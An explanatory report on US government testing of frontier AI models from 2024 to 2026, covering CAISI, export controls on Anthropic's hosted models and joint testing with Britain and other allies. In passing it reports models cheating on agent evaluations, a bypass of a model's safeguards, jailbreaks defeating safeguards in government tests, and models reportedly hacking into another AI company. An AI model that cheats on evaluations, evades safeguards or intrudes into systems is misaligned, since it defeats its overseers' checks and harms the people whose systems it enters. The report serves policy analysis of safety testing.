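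Later assessments took a similar approach. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models in 2026 by combining results from nine widely used public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning into one measure of ability. A single measure makes models easier to rank, but it can hide the fact that a model with average overall ability is dangerous in one field. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 that summer.

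CAISI also worked on testing methods. Its research blog covered models that cheat on agent evaluations. In March 2026 it began a project with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It asked the public to comment on draft guidance for automated benchmark tests.

Much less is public about the testing of American models. The institute had published joint reports with Britain on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, but CAISI never published reports on most of its 40-odd evaluations, so outsiders know that the tests took place but don't know most of the results.

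### Agreements with five companies

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered access to models and joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. NIST said at the time that the planned evaluations would build on Biden's executive order and on promises that companies had made to his administration, but the agreements outlasted the order.

By May 2026 the companies and CAISI had renegotiated the terms. NIST said the new terms reflected Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). On 5 May CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

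NIST's official reasons for testing emphasised safety research and ways to reduce risks in 2024, but in 2026 they emphasised information sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear government view of "the state of international AI competition". Under both presidents, developers gave early access to their models in return for test findings. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, though its list of five omits Meta.

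The 2026 agreements also allowed for classified testing. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments, while NIST said only that the agreements supported such testing. CAISI's task list gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, so security agencies would probably lead much of the classified testing. That would bring in more expertise, but less of the work could become public.

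Anthropic's agreement survived a dispute between the company and other parts of the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic and CAISI still renegotiated their agreement. Without it, CAISI would have lost its early look at some of the most capable models, and Anthropic would have lost a technical partner in a hostile government.

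Later in May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, but it left foreign governments and the public with few ways to follow what the companies had agreed to, although NIST had also emailed out the announcement.

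### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He gave up equity in Anthropic and moved across the country for the job. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic.

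The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had properly started, but in both he lost the job almost at once.

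Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. His background suited a body that was working more closely with security agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that he had resigned after three months. The department gave CyberScoop no reason.

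Arvind Raman, an engineer from Purdue University, then became acting director of CAISI. He had been sworn in as director of NIST only on 30 June, and ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) described him as leading both organisations in September. ABC News found that CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

This turnover makes the body harder to run and to staff. The Action Plan directed agencies to recruit leading researchers, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. A candidate who would have to move house and give up valuable shares now knows that the White House may object to their former employer within a week.

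### The pause in publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out Trump's 2 June executive order on advanced AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Five months later ABC News said CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

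The pause was not complete, because CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the Journal's story. This may be because officials were mainly worried about disclosing what American models could do. Anyone could already download and test GLM-5.2, so a public report on it revealed little that others could not find out themselves.

Some secrecy can be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into well-protected systems could help attackers. The British institute withheld its biology results on o1 in 2024 but published its other findings. A summary can leave out the dangerous details and still show other governments, customers and researchers whether a model's safeguards held.

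Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the reported order in a letter to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser, which his office released on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He wanted CAISI to resume publishing, praised it as a trusted resource for American developers, and pointed to its public comparisons with Chinese models. Budd argued that open testing helps the United States compete, which was also one of the administration's reasons for keeping CAISI.

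### The same work, with less independence

Supporters of the body saw continuity from the start. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Almost a year later, press reports largely supported this view. Axios had expected CAISI to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but reported in May 2026 that it was still testing. Tom's Hardware also judged that its core function had stayed much the same.

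Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that the administration has been able to sideline CAISI. It cites the removal of Burns, the deleted web page and the halt to public reports. In November ABC News said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that closer ties to the president would bring the body more attention and perhaps more money.

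Both readings fit the evidence because testing continued, and expanded up to May 2026, while control over the body's leadership and publications visibly tightened. Most of that tightening came between April and June 2026, more than a year after Trump took office. The change of president had altered the body's purpose and vocabulary, but its most serious loss of independence came from a later shift within his administration.

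The institute's independence had never been secure, though. Under Biden it was also an office inside the Commerce Department, and no law would have stopped the secretary from replacing its director or withholding a report. The critics have not shown that anyone has altered a finding, but the pause makes such interference harder to detect. The figure of more than 40 evaluations dates from before the pause, so it doesn't show whether CAISI has kept up the same pace since.

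## US review of new models and foreign access to them

The Trump administration changed the terms of foreign access to new American models five times between June and October 2026, a period with no election.

| Date in 2026 | US action | Effect on foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence to provide Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person | Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide |
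| 26 June | Commerce exempts selected partners from the Mythos 5 requirement | Only US organisations get the model back |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement | Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day |
| September (reported on the 25th) | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute | British testers have to wait for a US review |
| October (reported on the 11th) | The White House drops the request | Developers may share models early again |

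### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic's first Mythos model had raised concern about AI systems that can break into software. Most of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defending government and private computer systems. One section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary review, which would work as follows:

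- A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days end before public release, when the first outside partners receive the model, although press accounts often describe them as running up to the release itself. A foreign testing body would at best be one of those partners, so it could start only after the US government's turn. The order mentions no allied government or foreign tester. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, calls the arrangement a "preview before the preview".

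The order also gave security agencies the lead. It doesn't name CAISI, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST. Officials had reportedly considered a 90-day review but shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Trump ruled out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models, but he did not rule out using other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence under a different law.

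### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was meant for members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. About a day later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including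 its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Lutnick relaxed the requirement two weeks later. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, along with certain trusted American organisations and their foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

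Anthropic made concessions in return. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The dispute therefore left American testers with better access than they had before. The announcement contains no similar promise to foreign testers.

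### Is foreign use of a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and users access the models over the internet. The Commerce Department applied export law to this service in several steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system.
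2. The bureau can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
3. Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
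4. He treated the models themselves as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule had covered only model weights, which let someone run a copy, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.
5. He treated access to a model as a "release" of technology. Under the rules on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

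Most of the legal argument concerns the last step. Fable 5 users send it text and receive text back, while the weights stay on the server. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three opinions the bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under these opinions, remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

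The House also seemed to think that Commerce lacked the power to regulate remote use of controlled technology. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such use. The bill would have little purpose if Commerce already had that power.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible on its face and examines what it could cover. Model weights are the easiest to control, but a rule on weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them. A model's individual answers might also qualify as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could fit that definition.

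Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs. The essay also considers an argument Commerce could make, that access gives away the technology more slowly through "distillation", in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But the deemed-export rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

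The critics have the stronger argument under the existing rules, particularly on scope. Lutnick restricted Canadians and Britons partly under a provision about military intelligence in a few named countries. But the critics' case is weaker for the most intrusive kinds of testing, because a foreign government that received a model's weights would clearly be receiving an export.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had been building Fable 5 into its tools for lawyers, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and said the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). TechRadar's *The US government is being sued for executive order restricting foreign access* reported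 that Legion argued no existing export classification covers cloud-hosted models.

Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued. American courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in force, unless the government is likely to repeat it. No ruling appears to have followed by December 2026, so it remains unclear whether foreign use is an export. A win for Legion would have come too late for most users, because Anthropic had complied within hours.

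### The security case and the doubts about it

The government had a serious reason to worry about Fable 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so a reliable way around those safeguards could have given Mythos 5's abilities to anyone with an account. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass them. Rozenshtein reports Sacks as saying that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

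Anthropic disputes how much the technique achieved. It says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to other models, and that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If these results are right, attackers could have done nearly as much with other models after Fable 5 was taken offline.

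Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its account needs checking. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government gave few details of its evidence, and Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had confirmed Amazon's claims before Lutnick acted.

Even a serious weakness would not explain a rule based on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. The rule also excluded foreign testers who might have helped to find the next weakness. It makes more sense as protection against Chinese or Russian intelligence services, but that aim did not require restricting close allies.

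Some observers suspected that the June directive reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce did not explain why it had chosen Anthropic's models. Yet on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners after sharing their names with officials. The administration treated OpenAI more gently, but its concern about cyber abilities was evidently not limited to Anthropic.

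### What allied governments lost in June

Lutnick's directive covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute therefore needed a licence like any other foreign user. Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone, so the institute would have lost any ordinary access it had.

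Neither Anthropic nor the British government appears to have said whether the British institute's testing stopped. The institute may have had a special arrangement. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reported that some Glasswing members kept an older model, Mythos Preview, during the shutdown. The institute published findings on Mythos 5 later in the summer, but they don't establish what it could use between 12 and 30 June.

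In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026), and he made no distinction between allies and others. This removed the legal barrier for foreign testers but did not oblige Anthropic to give them access. The company was still working with the US government on when Glasswing's international partners could have Mythos 5.

The European Union's loss was more visible. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the directive ended that access within days. Chatham House presumed in early July that the EU would regain access.

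European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian that month. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Governments at the summit did discuss a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. This could protect members against another sudden loss of access, but Chatham House warns that it would increase fears of a gap in cyber defence between members and non-members. Allies also responded by looking harder at building their own models.

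### The unpublished framework

The US government was reviewing models before it had agreed on rules for the reviews. It worked with OpenAI before the public release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber later that month. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration was by then dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

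Officials showed the framework required by Order 14409 to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The White House had called the framework complete the day before, but her sources described a meeting to review a draft, and she could not establish whether the framework was final.

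Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy was harder to defend because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models.

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret, because a published threshold might show adversaries what American agencies can detect, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. These risks don't justify hiding the review procedure. Foreign governments need to know how long a review can last, who chooses the trusted partners and whether an allied testing body can be one, and this information wouldn't help an attacker.

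RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act sets out when its AI Office may demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help. Developers dislike giving a regulator access, but they can read the law and challenge a demand. The American framework imposes fewer formal obligations on them, but refusing access may be difficult in practice because the June directive showed what officials could do to a company that resisted.

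### British testers in September and October

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although similar US organisations had received it. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not tell ITPro why the institute had not received the model. The company had recently paused some external cyber tests, so it may have made the decision itself.

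The Financial Times reported that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. In public, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The spokesperson said of the risks of advanced AI that "no country can tackle them alone".

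Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until US officials had reviewed them. Officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle (2026). Stan also quotes a blunter reason, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

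Unlike the June directive, the White House's September request had no legal force, but it was aimed directly at foreign safety testing. It asked companies to stop giving the British institute the early access its work depends on. In June, the institute had lost access to a product along with millions of other users.

The security argument for a US head start is fairly strong. A model that is very good at finding security flaws will find them in American banks, hospitals and power grids, and a few weeks' head start would give US agencies time to fix the worst ones. Each additional organisation with early access also increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak.

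British testers may get no time with a model before its launch. If a US review takes 30 days and the developer launches on the 31st, the British institute can only test a model that is already in use. American users would lose out too, because the institute's reports helped OpenAI fix weaknesses in its safeguards in 2025. Chatham House argued more broadly in July that restrictions on foreign testing bodies weaken the evidence and trust that governments need in a shared crisis. A developer could avoid the problem by delaying its launch or letting both governments test at once, but either would need the US government's agreement.

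The White House announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September, together with Trump's "super intelligence" order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the announcement. CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* that Trump announced the force on 4 October, days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies.

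This preference for cooperation would allow the companies to set up a body that writes and enforces its own testing rules. Because the companies would run it, such a body might survive a change of president better than an executive order. Foreign governments would still have no right to influence its rules, and the body could not protect foreign governments' testers from another export directive.

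A week after Trump's announcement, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request about the British institute. The Straits Times (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers could again share models before release without displeasing the White House, and interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the British government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI. Butcher considered the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight over what came next.

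The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to. The White House could make the same request again without a vote, a published order or notice to the UK government.

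## Joint testing and information sharing with allies

Governments have organised joint tests in two main ways. The American and British institutes tested unreleased models together, while members of the International Network mostly tested models that anyone could download. American and British testers had worked on the same models for two years before the White House asked developers to delay British testing.

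| Step | US–UK tests before release (2024) | International Network exercises (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer lets both institutes use an unreleased model for a limited period | Members mostly use open-weight models, which need no permission |
| Tasks | Each institute chooses or writes its own | Lead institutes choose most tasks, and other members translate them and add some |
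| Running the model | Each institute runs its own tests | Lead institutes run the main tests, and some members run variations |
| Scoring | Each institute scores its own tests, often with a second model and human checks | A second model scores answers, and speakers of each language check them |
| Publication | The two institutes publish a joint report after the release | Members publish a joint report |

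A US administration can stop a joint pre-release test of a model by withdrawing its institute or restricting the model. Network exercises can go ahead without the United States, and one did in July 2025.

### The US–UK memorandum of April 2024

The two governments agreed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary, the institutes intended to:

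- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- do technical research together and explore exchanges of staff
- share information from across their work, in line with national laws, regulations and contracts.

The reference to contracts matters because the institutes' most sensitive information comes from companies. NIST would not release its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't tell which findings the American testers are allowed to share with the UK.

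Before those agreements, information was already moving the other way, from Britain to the United States. In June 2024 the British institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its results to the Americans, according to a passage from Anthropic's model card quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post. According to the post, the British probably had only shallow access, which would make it harder to bring out dangerous abilities.

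The memorandum also survived a change of government in Britain. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government agreed to it, and Labour won the general election that July. The institutes published their two joint reports in November and December 2024, when Labour was in power and the Biden administration was in its last weeks.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet together

The November report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. Before running the full set of tests, the testers ran trial versions, looked for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts and test environments. They adapted their agents mainly to Anthropic's models, which may have put the OpenAI models in the comparison at a disadvantage. The institutes accepted this because they mainly wanted to avoid missing a dangerous new ability.

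| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
| Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47 cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% solved | 64% solved |
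| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% solved | 35% solved |

The Americans tested the model's biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra tools, the model did much worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British withheld their biology results for this model and later for o1.

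Unlike the o1 test, this one also covered safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most of the American tests. The British testers could routinely get around the safeguards with public and private jailbreaks, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before release, but warned that the results did not show whether the model was safe to release.

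Such scores can change substantially from one report to the next. In their December report on o1, the institutes compared it with four models from their November report, the upgraded Sonnet and three older ones. The best score among those four rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice-level tasks and fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning test. The published summaries don't explain the changes, but the testers may have redesigned their agents or left a model out of one comparison. Governments that exchange only final scores could easily misread them, so they also need each other's prompts, settings and records of what the model did.

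The US and UK governments continued to test Anthropic's models before release after Trump took office. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how each body tested several versions of the company's "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Each body had its own agreement with Anthropic. Under such agreements, a developer can combine findings from two governments even if the governments share nothing with each other.

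### The Network's three published exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | United States, Britain and Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cyber) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cyber) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Resisting harmful requests, and hacking challenges | Handling fraud and private data as an agent, and hacking challenges |
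| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 in the part on fraud and data leaks |
| US role | Joint lead, ran tests | Input on the cyber analysis | None |
| Main result | Small differences in method changed scores by several points | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English | Both agents failed more than half of the safety tasks on average |

In November 2024, the three lead institutes tested Meta's Llama model on public benchmarks, some of which were already too easy for leading models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that they accepted this because they wanted to practise testing together. Singapore first scored the model at 89.9% on school mathematics problems, while the US institute scored it at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and output logs, and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers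 and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If all three governments had set a safety threshold at 80, the United States would have reached a different conclusion from its partners about the same model.

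In February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, the Network presented its second exercise in Paris. Members translated about 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards worked in languages from French to Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were generally within 10–15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

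Britain ran the cyber part of the joint testing on Mistral Large, using the public Cybench challenges and a private French test. All the teams used Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, which saved much of the time they had spent reconciling methods in November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the United States with input on the cyber part. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which describes the language tests, does not list the United States among the participants.

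The third exercise, in July 2025, tested models working as agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three situations: a user asks for something harmful, a file contains hidden malicious instructions, and an ordinary request could expose private information. Singapore ran 156 tasks per language with simulated tools. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed about 23%.

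Those rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by using a tool incorrectly. About 30% of harmless tasks in English failed during execution. The scoring was also unreliable. Two other models judged the agents and disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and language. When they disagreed, the judges were usually too lenient. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

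In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed one test setting at a time and found that most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task barely improved its results, and ten attempts per task gave little more certainty than five. Testers can therefore save money on similar tests, although stronger models might make better use of a higher text limit.

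The United States did not take part in the July exercise, but the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written and published. Partners can keep using their copies of published code after the government that wrote it stops taking part.

### Who led and who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes what each member did in the three exercises. It has 29 records, one for every member in each exercise except the United States in the third. The table gives the totals.

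| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya checked answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks. Adan and colleagues argue that a member in Kenya's position contributes to an evaluation without gaining the ability to conduct one. They recommend giving each participant direct access to models and computing power, and letting each lead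 part of an exercise.

The report on the first exercise names only its three leads, so the other seven members may have done more than the table shows. Published reports also don't show whether Kenya wanted to run models but lacked the means, or agreed to specialise. Canada is a rich country and has no record of running models either, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Judging by the totals, the Network seems to have depended less on the United States for these exercises than the American role in founding it implied. It lost one of its original leads, but Singapore and Britain led and ran tests in all three exercises. If a British government cut its institute's international work, joint testing could now suffer more than it did from the American absence in July 2025.

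### From joint tests to common guidance

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States had been its first chair. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treated the change as part of a wider trend. The British and American bodies had both dropped the word from their names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

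The governments confirmed these changes after the San Diego meeting, which CAISI hosted alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. At the meeting, members talked with people from industry and technical organisations about automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores most of a test. On 13 February 2026 NIST announced that the Network had published a list of agreed practices and open questions.

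The members agreed on principles for setting a test's objectives, making its results reproducible and being transparent about its methods, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They had not settled how to test complete AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, or what information to share. They planned to continue the discussion at the India summit that month.

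The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science developed this work into guidance at its Seoul meeting, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of large language models, starting with how to define a test's purpose and choose suitable evaluations. Common guidance could prevent some of the errors that the three lead institutes had to trace by hand in 2024.

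### Has the Network become nominal?

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is therefore "increasingly nominal". The first half of this claim is well supported. In eight months, the United States went from joint lead to minor contributor to not taking part. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025, although they included everything available up to October 2026.

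Nine members completed the July 2025 exercise without the United States, and it was more ambitious than the American-led pilot. The Network then agreed on common practices and turned them into guidance, which is a form of coordination even without joint testing. The lack of a later exercise is a loss, but it doesn't show that the American absence was the cause, because members may have decided to settle their methods first.

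CAISI's account also indicates that there was no general US withdrawal. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST says the resulting consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST has an interest in emphasising American influence, and hosting a meeting requires less commitment than giving partners staff time, models or results. Still, the United States was helping to write the methods other governments would use, even though it had stopped visibly testing models with them.

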